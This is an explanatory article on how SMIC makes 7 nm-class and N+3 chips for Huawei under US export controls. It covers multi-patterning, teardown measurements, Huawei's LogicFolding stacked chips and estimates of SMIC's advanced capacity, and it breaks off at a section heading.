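# SMIC's Advanced Chip Production and the Diversion of Chips and Equipment to Huawei

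## SMIC, Huawei and the chip controls

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker. It is also the main domestic producer of the advanced processors that Huawei, a Chinese electronics and telecommunications company, designs for its phones and artificial intelligence systems. Since 2019 the United States has used export controls to keep both companies from getting the foreign machines and chips they want. SMIC has still made chips for Huawei at a level of technology that the controls were meant to prevent. How SMIC makes these chips, how many it makes and whose machines it uses are disputed, partly because neither company publishes much about the work.

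### From design to finished chip

A chip begins as a design, a set of computer files that lay out billions of transistors (microscopic switches) and the wiring between them. Some companies, such as Intel, both design and make chips, while others only design them and are called fabless because they own no fab, or chip factory. Fabless firms buy fabrication from one company and assembly, testing and packaging from another (U.S. House of Representatives hearing paper, 2021). SMIC and its much larger Taiwanese rival, TSMC, are foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, is fabless.

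The foundry makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 8 or 12 inches across. Workers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material, shine light through a stencil to print a pattern, and etch the pattern in. They then add more layers, and finishing the wafer can take another 1,000 steps or more, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2026), a background memo for members of Congress. One wafer usually carries hundreds of copies of the chip, which are called dies once a saw has cut them apart. A packaging company tests the dies and seals them in a housing that protects them and connects them to the rest of the machine. An AI chip may hold several dies in one package.

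Estimates of how many chips SMIC can supply depend heavily on yield, the share of dies that work. A fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 80 large dies on each, produces 240,000 working dies at a yield of 30 per cent and 480,000 at 60 per cent. Capacity figures do not account for yield. The OECD measures a fab by wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers it can process in a month, regardless of yield or die size. It also converts all figures to 8-inch wafers. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so 10,000 12-inch wafers a month become 22,500 in the OECD's unit. Two capacity figures for the same fab can therefore differ by more than a factor of two simply because they use different units.

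The two broad types of chip are logic and memory. Logic chips calculate. They include a computer's central processor, the graphics processors on which most AI models train, and more specialised AI chips. Memory chips store data. The committee's memo distinguishes DRAM, which is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off, from NAND, which is slower but keeps them. An AI chip needs both logic and memory. Its logic dies are of little use if data reaches them too slowly, so designers place stacks of DRAM, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside them. SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's AI chips.

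Engineers sort logic chips by process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as "65 nm" or "5 nm". A smaller number means a newer generation with more transistors in the same area. The number once referred to a real dimension on the chip but is now only a label, and one company's 7 nm process need not match another's. SMIC calls the processes that follow its 14 nm node N+1, N+2 and N+3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026), which draws on an interview with SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng. N+2 is roughly a 7 nm process, and N+3 lies between 7 and 5 nm. Xie said that Chinese logic chips now perform at 7 nm and 5 nm levels. His claim is about finished products, whose speed also depends on design and packaging, so it is weak evidence of how densely SMIC can pack transistors or how many of its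 dies work.

### How Huawei came to depend on SMIC

Zhang Rujing founded SMIC in April 2000. The company is based in Shanghai, has fabs in several Chinese cities, and is partly state-owned, with the national chip fund among its large shareholders. Its revenue in 2025 was $9.33 billion, less than TSMC took in during a single quarter of 2020. Most of SMIC's revenue has come from older chips. In the third quarter of 2021, processes at 28 nm and finer brought in only 18 per cent of its wafer revenue. SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in November 2019. By the following summer, TSMC had its 5 nm process in volume production and made 36 per cent of its wafer revenue from 7 nm chips, according to its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020).

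Huawei was then one of the largest electronics companies in the world. AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments in September* ranked it second in smartphones, behind Samsung and ahead of Apple, and first in telecommunications equipment. HiSilicon designed Huawei's main processors and TSMC made them. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020).

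The US government ended this arrangement in two steps. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, added Huawei to its Entity List, which meant that companies needed a licence to send it American goods. BIS cited, among other grounds, criminal charges that Huawei had conspired to provide prohibited financial services to Iran and had obstructed the investigation. A processor made in a Taiwanese fab did not count as an American good, however, and HiSilicon continued to design chips with US software and order them from foundries that used US machines.

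The second step closed that gap. On 15 May 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020) that chips made to Huawei's designs would fall under US rules if they were the direct product of certain American chipmaking equipment, even if that equipment was in another country. This extended the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to foreign goods made with US technology. The text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) required a licence when there was knowledge that the goods were going to a designated company. Foundries had 120 days to ship chips they had already started making.

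TSMC complied at once. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang told investors that July that the company had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May and did not plan to ship to it after 14 September. TSMC still expected revenue to grow by more than 20 per cent that year in dollar terms, because other customers were taking up the freed capacity. When an analyst asked on the same call whether TSMC might build an advanced fab without American content, chief executive C.C. Wei said that progress would then be "extremely difficult" and that TSMC was not trying to do so.

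Wei's answer explains why Huawei could not move to another foreign supplier: any foundry good enough for its best designs used the same American machines and came under the same rule. SMIC used them too, and the rule as written covers its fabs as well as TSMC's. But SMIC was the most advanced foundry in China and answered to a government that opposed the controls. Huawei turned to SMIC, and the switch set it back by years. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC. TSMC had already been selling chips of that class in large volume three years earlier.

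### The American case and the Chinese objection

BIS had meanwhile put SMIC itself on the Entity List, on 18 December 2020. The U.S. Department of Commerce cited China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, a state policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and unnamed "entities of concern" in the Chinese arms industry. BIS would by default deny licences for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nm or below. An official described this as a precaution. In a call with reporters covered by Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020), the official said that SMIC was mainly making older chips and would "certainly" need an American tool to reach 10 nm.

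The US government made its fullest official case for the controls on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them from named companies to China's advanced chip industry as a whole. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) argued that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make military planning and decisions faster and more accurate, and to track its own citizens. The new rule also moved the threshold for advanced non-planar logic chips to 16 or 14 nm. Counts of SMIC's advanced capacity commonly start at 7 nm-class processes, so they can leave out fabs that the rule treats as advanced.

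Washington can act on this case because few countries make chipmaking equipment. According to the committee memo, companies in the United States and Japan together supply over 70 per cent of the world's wafer fabrication equipment. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Some supporters of the controls also have a broader aim than the military one. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) that SMIC's production for Huawei could help China overtake the United States in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

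Beijing rejects the security argument as a pretext. In June 2026, He Yongqian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce, accused the United States of abusing export controls "in the name of national security" and harming Chinese companies and global supply chains, according to *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (闫, 2026). China made a similar complaint the following month, when members of Congress moved to add three more export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). He Yongqian's objection concerns trade and fair treatment and does not address the claim that Chinese forces use the chips.

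The United States is still expanding the controls. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule against the remote use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who expect such measures to restrict China's computing power somewhat and also push buyers towards domestic chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in early December the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to attach the three measures to the defence bill. One would bar sales to China of AI chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

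| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| 15 May 2020 | The US extends its rules to foreign-made chips of Huawei's design, and TSMC stops taking Huawei's orders |
| 18 December 2020 | BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips, and equipment for advanced fabs, across China |
| August 2023 | Huawei launches the Mate 60 Pro with a 7 nm-class SMIC processor |
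| November 2024 | TSMC stops making the most advanced designs of its Chinese customers |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS warns that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips may break US rules |
| 3 December 2026 | Three more export-control bills clear the way to join the US defence bill |

### Four things people call diversion

In export control, diversion means that goods reach a user or a use that the licence or the rules do not allow. The usual safeguard is the end-use check, a visit to see whether the goods are where the buyer promised. In China, these visits depend on the government's cooperation. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a host government did not allow a check within 60 days, it would put the company on the Unverified List, a warning list, and that after another 60 days it could begin moving the company to the Entity List. Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce official in charge of enforcement,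 said the aim was to prevent "the risk of diversion" of US technology.

In debates about SMIC and Huawei, "diversion" can refer to four different events, and proving that one happened does not establish that the others did.

McCaul's letter concerns the risk that machines sold for SMIC's older production lines will end up working on its advanced ones. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licences for SMIC South, which runs the company's most advanced line, but placed few restrictions on the rest of SMIC. A supplier could therefore get a licence to send a machine to an unrestricted building connected to SMIC South by a wafer bridge, a passage for moving wafers between fabs. The machine could then process SMIC South's wafers without being moved. McCaul added that Chinese law lets the government compel a company to hand over goods regardless of the terms of a US licence. SMIC's 7 nm chips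 are weaker evidence than the "smoking gun" he called them, because his own letter gives a lawful explanation as well as an unlawful one: BIS had probably approved enough licences for SMIC to stockpile what it needed.

Huawei can also obtain chips from Taiwan without SMIC's involvement. A company with no declared link to Huawei orders them from a foreign foundry and passes them on. By the time McCaul wrote in November 2024, Reuters had reported on a TSMC chip in a Huawei product. That month, TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese customers that it would stop making their most advanced chips, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*. This route makes SMIC's output harder to count, because a Huawei AI chip may contain dies that SMIC didn't make.

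SMIC's own deliveries to Huawei are also called diversion, although SMIC is a Chinese foundry making chips for the Chinese company that designed them. The sale breaks no Chinese law. US law applies only because the machines and design software contain American technology. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that a US licence was probably needed both when the designer sent its files to the fab and when the fab sent back the finished chips, even if neither left China. BIS named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D AI chips as presumptively covered, and warned that anyone who used such chips without authorisation, in any country, risked penalties including prison. It made an exception for those who obtain a chip only to analyse it, for instance by taking it apart.

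That guidance was cautious, saying the chips were "likely" made in violation of BIS rules. Alan Estevez, who then headed the agency, had been equally careful about the phone processor at a House hearing in March 2024. When McCaul asked whether SMIC had broken the rules, he answered "Potentially, yes", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC Potentially Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024). He would not confirm that an investigation existed. He also treated the manufacturer's identity as an assumption, saying "We'll assume that it was SMIC", as Bloomberg Law's *SMIC ‘Potentially’ Broke Law If It Made Huawei Chip, US Says* (2024) reported.

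Lastly, chips or machines may reach a military user, which is the US government's stated reason for the controls. Showing that this has happened requires tracing them to a buyer such as an army unit, a weapons institute or a supplier to one of them. A phone processor is not evidence either way. A Commerce official said in December 2020 that the department had "hard evidence" that SMIC's clients were using its chips to support the Chinese military. That accusation is against SMIC's customers and does not establish how much SMIC knew. In March 2026, US officials accused SMIC itself of supplying chipmaking tools to Iran's military.

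## How SMIC makes 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV machines

SMIC prints its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at a wavelength of 193 nm. TSMC, Samsung and Intel print the finest layers of their newest chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm, but SMIC has no EUV machines. It makes up for the longer wavelength by building each fine pattern in several rounds, a method called multi-patterning. TSMC had already used this method with DUV light in its first 7 nm process, and ran more than 100,000 wafers a month through that process with a type of ASML machine that SMIC also uses, according to Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*.

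### The limit of a single exposure

Chip engineers describe a pattern of parallel lines by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next, measured centre to centre. The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air. Immersion machines, the best DUV type, reach 1.35 by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the angle of the light, the design of the stencil and the quality of the light-sensitive coating. Engineers try to lower k1, but it cannot physically go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

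With k1 at 0.27, an immersion machine can print a half-pitch of 0.27 × 193 / 1.35, or about 39 nm, which puts the lines about 77 nm apart. At the k1 floor of 0.25, they would still be 71.5 nm apart. The same calculation for a standard EUV machine, with a numerical aperture of 0.33, gives a line spacing of about 22 nm, although fabs use wider spacings in practice.

A 7 nm-class chip needs lines much closer together than 77 nm. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports measurements of the wiring in a chip made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. In the middle layers the wires were 80 to 82 nm apart, just far enough apart to print with one exposure. In the layer closest to the transistors they were 32.5 nm apart.

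### Halving the spacing, twice

The usual way to get below the limit is self-aligned double patterning. If the fab starts with lines 80 nm apart, it goes like this:

1. The fab prints a row of temporary lines, called mandrels, 80 nm apart.
2. It coats the surface with a thin, even film that covers the tops and side walls of the mandrels.
3. It etches straight down and clears the film from every flat surface. The film on the side walls survives, as two thin strips for each mandrel.
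4. It removes the mandrels. The strips, called spacers, now stand 40 nm apart, and the fab uses them as a stencil to etch the layer below.

In quadruple patterning, the fab uses these spacers as a second set of mandrels and repeats steps 2 to 4, which leaves lines 20 nm apart. From the 77 nm limit, double patterning reaches about 39 nm and quadruple patterning about 19 nm.

The measurements of N+3 fit this scheme closely. The second and third wiring layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which double patterning can make from mandrels 76 and 80 nm apart. The lowest layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, so double patterning would need mandrels 65 nm apart. No immersion machine can print those in one exposure, so Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC uses quadruple patterning for that layer. They concluded the same for the fins, the upright strips of silicon that carry current through each transistor.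 The fins are about 32 nm apart, which quadruple patterning can make from mandrels 128 nm apart.

The cross-sections cannot show what wavelength of light SMIC used. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double from quadruple patterning, but they did not use their images to assign any layer to EUV or DUV. The claim that SMIC works without EUV is an inference from the machines it has been able to buy, and the heavy use of quadruple patterning is consistent with it.

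### What the extra steps cost

A fab could also split the lines between two stencils, or masks, and print one set after the other, but the second set would have to land exactly between the first. Spacers avoid that problem because the thickness of the film sets their position. However, the film runs all the way round each mandrel and leaves closed loops, so the fab needs further exposures to cut the loops into separate wires. Those cuts have to line up with a pattern two or four times finer than the machine itself can print. In N+3's lowest wiring layer, the lines are 21.5 to 24 nm wide and the gaps are about 10 nm, so an alignment error of a few nanometres would take up much of the gap.

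More masks also mean more time on the lithography machines, which are the scarcest. Patel and colleagues estimated that N+2, SMIC's previous process, has more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. They assumed that a machine exposes 165 wafers an hour, half the rate ASML advertises. At that speed, each wafer needs about 22 minutes of exposure time in total, and ten more masks would cut a machine's output by a seventh. The spacers themselves need no exposure, but making them takes time on deposition and etching machines.

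Every processing step adds a chance of ruining a die. Patel and colleagues had heard from sources in China that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre in 2023, about twice as many as TSMC's N5 and N6 processes, though they acknowledged that this was hearsay. They also noted that the transistors in published images looked clean and that phones with the same chip performed similarly, both of which are evidence against the 10 per cent yield that some commentators had quoted. N+3 is harder to make. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at the Canadian chip-analysis firm TechInsights, expected it to have significant yield problems, according to 3DTested. At a given defect rate, a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so a process that is good enough for phone chips may be poor for large AI chips.

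The only worked cost estimate comes from the same 2023 analysis, in which Patel and colleagues calculated that lithography for a 5 nm process would cost 55 to 60 per cent more without EUV. Since lithography makes up about 30 per cent of the cost of such a process, the total would rise by 17 or 18 per cent, which they rounded to 20. This excludes losses from defective dies. SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng gave no figure, but said in an interview reported by ChinaTechNews that multi-patterning takes longer and costs significantly more. He thought it better suited to specialised batches than to high-volume consumer goods. SMIC has nevertheless used it for phone processors, and Huawei ships tens of millions of phones, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

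### From 14 nm to N+3

Most of what outsiders know about these processes comes from analysts who buy Huawei's devices and cut the chips open.

SMIC's 14 nm process was its first to use fins. Earlier transistors were flat, and the gate, which switches the current, lay on top of the channel. A fin lets the gate act on the channel from three sides, so the transistor leaks less and can be smaller. N+1 followed as SMIC's first 7 nm-class process. By 2022, the research firm SemiAnalysis was reporting that SMIC had begun to ship chips made with it.

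TechInsights identified SMIC's N+2 process in August 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor in the Mate 60 Pro. Patel and colleagues called it a true 7 nm process by density, and heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports a common view that it closely copies TSMC's N7. The 9000S also allowed an unusually clean comparison with a Samsung process labelled "4 nm", because it contains a small processor core, the Arm A510, that Qualcomm had used unchanged in a 2022 chip made on that process. The two versions performed about equally well and drew about the same power. Patel and colleagues attribute this partly to Samsung's poor yield, so the result reflects Samsung's process as much as SMIC's.

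Huawei then stayed on N+2 for two years. When it launched a folding laptop in May 2025, the processor was rumoured to be a 5 nm chip. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that SMIC had made the processor on N+2.

N+3 appeared late that year in the Kirin 9030, which powers the Mate 80 series. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in December from its structure and dimensions. Most of TechInsights' measurements are available only to subscribers, and the fullest public account is by Ahmad and Wagner.

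They photographed the bare die and mapped its blocks, then cut slices thin enough for an electron beam to pass through, some across the fins and some across the gates. They did the same to a MediaTek Helio G99, a processor for cheap phones that TSMC makes on its N6 process, to compare the two foundries with one method. One slice through the graphics area puzzled them because its rows had three fins of one kind and five of the other. X-ray analysis of the materials showed that they had cut into a block of memory by mistake. This helped, because they needed both the memory and processor patterns to work out the 128 nm mandrel pitch with confidence. They took only a handful of slices and advise treating the exact sizes as approximate.

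Their results put N+3 close to N6. Chip designers assemble logic from standard cells, small blocks of transistors of uniform height. These cells are 228 nm high on N+3, compared with 252 nm on N+2 and 240 nm on N6. Gates are 57 nm apart on N+3, the same as on N6 and about 6 nm closer than on N+2. These dimensions give N+3 a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for N6. Density here is a standard weighted average of two common circuits, with a simple logic gate weighted at 60 per cent and a storage element at 40 per cent. It describes the density the process allows, not the actual number of transistors on the chip.

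Finer lines account for only part of the gain over N+2. SMIC also uses just two fins per transistor, where early fin processes had three or four, and separates neighbouring cells with one narrow break instead of a double one. It places each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which makes the cell shorter. TSMC's N6 does not do this. But two fins carry less current than three. N6 offers a faster three-fin cell for circuits that need it, while Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030.

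The die stayed at about 140 square millimetres. Huawei used the space it gained for an extra processor core, six graphics units instead of four, and larger caches (fast on-chip memory).

### Why "5 nm" is a disputed label

After measuring the Kirin 9030, TechInsights described N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology, "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Chinese and foreign commentators have often called N+3 a 5 nm process, as TechInsights itself did in June 2025, before it had seen a chip made with it. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, SMIC had published no roadmap that could settle the question.

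N+3 is not dense enough to fit the 5-nanometre label. TSMC's N5 packs about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre, and N+3 falls some 18 per cent short of that. In 2023 Patel and colleagues predicted that SMIC would offer a "5nm" N+3 with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 or 2026. The process arrived on time but was less dense than they predicted. It has about half the density of TSMC's current N3P, which Epoch AI's figures put at about 224 million.

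N+3's transistor density is about 38 per cent lower than that of the densest version of Intel's much newer 18A process, even though N+3's lowest wires are closer together. They are spaced at 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors, which are made on 18A. Intel runs its power lines along the back of the wafer, so it has less need to crowd the wires on the front. Ahmad and Wagner put the wire comparison in their headline and then called it cherry-picked. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* wrongly presented it as a claim that the Kirin 9030 Pro has 10 per cent more transistors per unit of area than Intel's chip.

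### What N+4 and N+5 could look like

The details of the next two processes are outside projections by Ahmad and Wagner, based on how much further N+3 could be shrunk. For N+4, they assume that SMIC removes one of the five wiring tracks in each cell and spaces the gates 54 nm apart. That would raise the density to about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's N5. The pitch of the third wiring layer would have to shrink from 40 to about 35 nm, which double patterning cannot achieve because the mandrels would be too close together, at 70 nm apart. The second layer would probably need quadruple patterning too. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own, but they expect the combination to take longer than the step from N+2 to N+3 and to leave less margin for error.

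N+5 would need a larger change. SMIC could move the power lines and some of the transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done with its power lines. The wires on the front could then spread out a little while the cells kept shrinking, to a density of about 164 million. SMIC would have to thin the wafer, align a second set of patterns on its back and add metal there.

| Process | Gate spacing | Cell height | Million transistors per mm² |
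|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 (2023) | 63 nm | 252 nm | about 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 (2025) | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 |

The N+2 density in the table is calculated from its cell size and is on the same scale as the others. Epoch AI also expects a gain of about 20 per cent from N+4, which it thinks Huawei will probably use for an AI chip due in late 2028. It expects both processes within about five years and thinks TSMC's best process will remain about twice as dense as SMIC's over that period.

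### LogicFolding

Huawei's other way forward is to stack transistors in layers. Its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, described this approach, called LogicFolding, in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (May 2026). She proposed that the industry measure progress by the time a signal takes to get through a system, written as τ (tau), instead of by transistor size.

A processor's clock can run no faster than its slowest signal path allows, and in a modern chip wiring causes much of the delay on that path. A wire's resistance and its capacity to hold charge both grow with its length, so the delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length. Designers break up long wires with small amplifiers called buffers, but these take up space and use power. Dividing a circuit between two stacked layers lets some signals travel a few micrometres up or down instead of a long way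 across the die.

Huawei's partners make the two layers on separate wafers, then use hybrid bonding to join the wafers face to face, copper pad to copper pad. The pads in the first product are 1.5 micrometres apart, about twice the spacing of the topmost wires. He Tingbo wants the ratio of pad spacing to wire spacing to be below 3, and ideally close to 1, so that designers can treat the joint as one more wiring layer. She reported that folding a sample processor core shortened its wires by about 30 per cent and more than halved the number of clock buffers.

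Wafer bonders are also easier to get than EUV machines. TechSoda quotes B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, as saying that Huawei chose to bond whole wafers because the machines that bond individual dies are under strict export controls. Epoch AI lists neither type of bonder as controlled, but both sources agree that wafer bonders are available. A fab that bonds individual dies can test them first and discard the bad ones, whereas bonding whole wafers can join good dies to bad ones.

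Huawei unveiled the first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a tri-fold phone on 7 September 2026, as Caixin reported in *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). The Mate 90 range followed on 1 October. Only the most expensive of its three main models, the Pro Max, has the new chip, according to Chu's *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (2026).

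Independent analysts soon took the Kirin 9050 Pro apart. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) describes photographs by the analyst Kurnal that show two dies of identical size, about 121 square millimetres each. Because the dies are stacked, the chip takes up less room than the Kirin 9030 but uses about 70 per cent more silicon. Geekerwan, a Chinese technology channel, had a laboratory cut through one of the chips. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports Geekerwan's conclusion that SMIC made the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on N+2, which neither SMIC nor Huawei has confirmed. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals through the lower die, and the clearance around them takes up 8 per cent of its usable area.

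It is unclear how far this chip folds logic. Downing (2026) points out in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower die holds mostly cache and input-output circuits. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die. Bùi sees a real difference because each major block of the Kirin spans both dies, with the calculating units directly above their caches, and the connections are much denser than AMD's. He Tingbo's definition covers memory as well as logic, so the chip meets it. But her paper also describes splitting the logic gates of a single critical path between layers, and the published teardowns show little sign of that so far. She did call this first version "deliberately conservative".

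### Huawei's density and power figures

Huawei says that folding raised transistor density from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre in one generation. Neither figure is comparable with those in the table, because Huawei calculates density differently. The 155 million figure is for the Kirin 9030, which Ahmad and Wagner put at 113.4 million. Huawei divides two transistors by the gate spacing times the cell height, which gives 154 million with the measured values of 57 nm and 228 nm. The 238 million figure also counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. On the foundries' usual measure, it is about 174 million, still counting both layers.

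Huawei's roadmap expects 292 million by 2030 and 400 million in 2031, which the company compares with a 1.4 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner apply the same adjustment to these figures and get 215 and 295 million. Using Huawei's counting method, they get 460 million for a 2026 AMD AI chip with two stacked layers from TSMC. The jump in 2031 probably requires a third layer or some other large change, and Huawei has not said which. Huawei plans to use folding in its phone chips for several years before bringing it to its Ascend AI chips around 2030.

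The claim about power doesn't depend on how one counts layers. He Tingbo's May paper reported "41%" better power efficiency for the main processor cores. The English abstract of the version she posted in July, *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems*, calls it a 41 per cent reduction in power at equal performance. That is a bigger claim, because a chip that does the same work on 41 per cent less power is 69 per cent more efficient. According to TechSoda's summary of the July version, the cores now run at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1. Switching power varies with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would save about a third at the same clock speed, and shorter wires could supply the rest. The claimed saving is therefore physically plausible, but it rests on Huawei's own measurements.

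Stacking raises a concern about heat because the lower layer warms the upper one. He Tingbo responded in September with *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, which ChinaXiv's *“韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (2026) lists among her work. The paper argues that moving signals uses most of a chip's energy, so shorter wires make it cooler. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein called the chip an underrated breakthrough but named heat and yield as problems for mass production, according to IT之家. The clock speed has risen from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, and Huawei is aiming for 4 GHz in 2029. It has working silicon for the 2027 chip but only designs for the two after that.

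### Does the node name matter?

Xie Zhifeng replies that customers buy performance, and that how a chip achieves it is secondary. He notes that some commercial processors from 5 nm and 4 nm lines have run hot and wasted power. The A510 comparison supports him, since SMIC's 7 nm-class version matched one with a 4 nm label. Better design also explains part of Huawei's progress. The Kirin 9030's graphics processor is 70 to 79 per cent faster than its predecessor's in two standard tests, far more than the new process alone would provide. The 42 per cent gain that Huawei advertises for its newest folding phone is weaker evidence. TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) shows that the figure describes the whole device and compares it with a model that used an N+2 chip, so it combines the effects of folding, a newer process and a new design.

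SMIC's disadvantage shows in performance per watt. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's small low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner blame both the older process and Huawei's core designs, and nobody outside Huawei can cleanly separate the two effects. A denser process lets a designer use more transistors at a lower voltage, which is hard to make up for through design alone.

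Folding should narrow Huawei's gap with Apple. Bernstein estimates that Huawei's phone chips are now about three years behind Apple's, compared with about four years for the previous generation. If Huawei's claimed 41 per cent power reduction is right, its main core would need about 2.7 watts for work that used to take 4.5, still well above the 1 watt of Apple's low-power core.

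## How much advanced capacity SMIC has

SMIC publishes a single capacity figure for all its fabs and processes. It was 1.117 million wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.097 million in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). The company does not disclose how much of that is at 7 nm-class nodes or better. Outside estimates of this advanced capacity for around the start of 2026 range from fewer than 20,000 12-inch wafers a month for all of China to about 45,000 for SMIC alone.

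### What SMIC reports

SMIC's published total of 1.117 million wafers a month is in 8-inch equivalents. Its *Interim Report* (2026) uses the same conversion factor as the OECD, 2.25, which makes the total about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month. SMIC could not make that many, because some of its fabs handle only 8-inch wafers, which brought in 21.1 per cent of its wafer revenue. The converted figure is still the one to compare with the outside estimates, which are in 12-inch wafers. Advanced capacity of 20,000 wafers a month would be 4 per cent of SMIC's total, and 60,000 would be 12 per cent.

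SMIC also reported that it used 97.3 per cent of its capacity, up from 93.7 per cent a quarter earlier, based on the wafers it produced divided by its estimated capacity for the quarter. This is a company-wide average, and older products did much to raise it. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the quarter's unexpectedly high revenue to specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which combine power control with ordinary circuits (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Zhao called these AI-related because they go into the equipment around AI processors. SMIC shifted capacity to them from phone and some consumer chips, according to the Chinese broker Everbright Securities (付 and 王, 2026, *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*). SMIC's phone revenue fell by about 10 per cent from a year earlier, even though phone processors are the best-documented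 product of its advanced lines.

SMIC used to break down its revenue by process node, which let investors follow its advanced lines. It still gave that breakdown for the third quarter of 2021 but had dropped it by the third quarter of 2023, when the tables DIGITIMES compiled from its results divided sales by application, market and wafer size. The results for 2026 use the same three categories.

Estimating SMIC's advanced capacity from its total revenue requires the price of an advanced wafer, which SMIC does not publish. In the third quarter, SMIC earned an average of about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent wafer, or about $2,270 per 12-inch wafer. If, for illustration, an advanced wafer sold for three times that, 60,000 a month would bring in about 40 per cent of SMIC's wafer revenue, and 20,000 a month would bring in about 13 per cent.

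### What outsiders count instead

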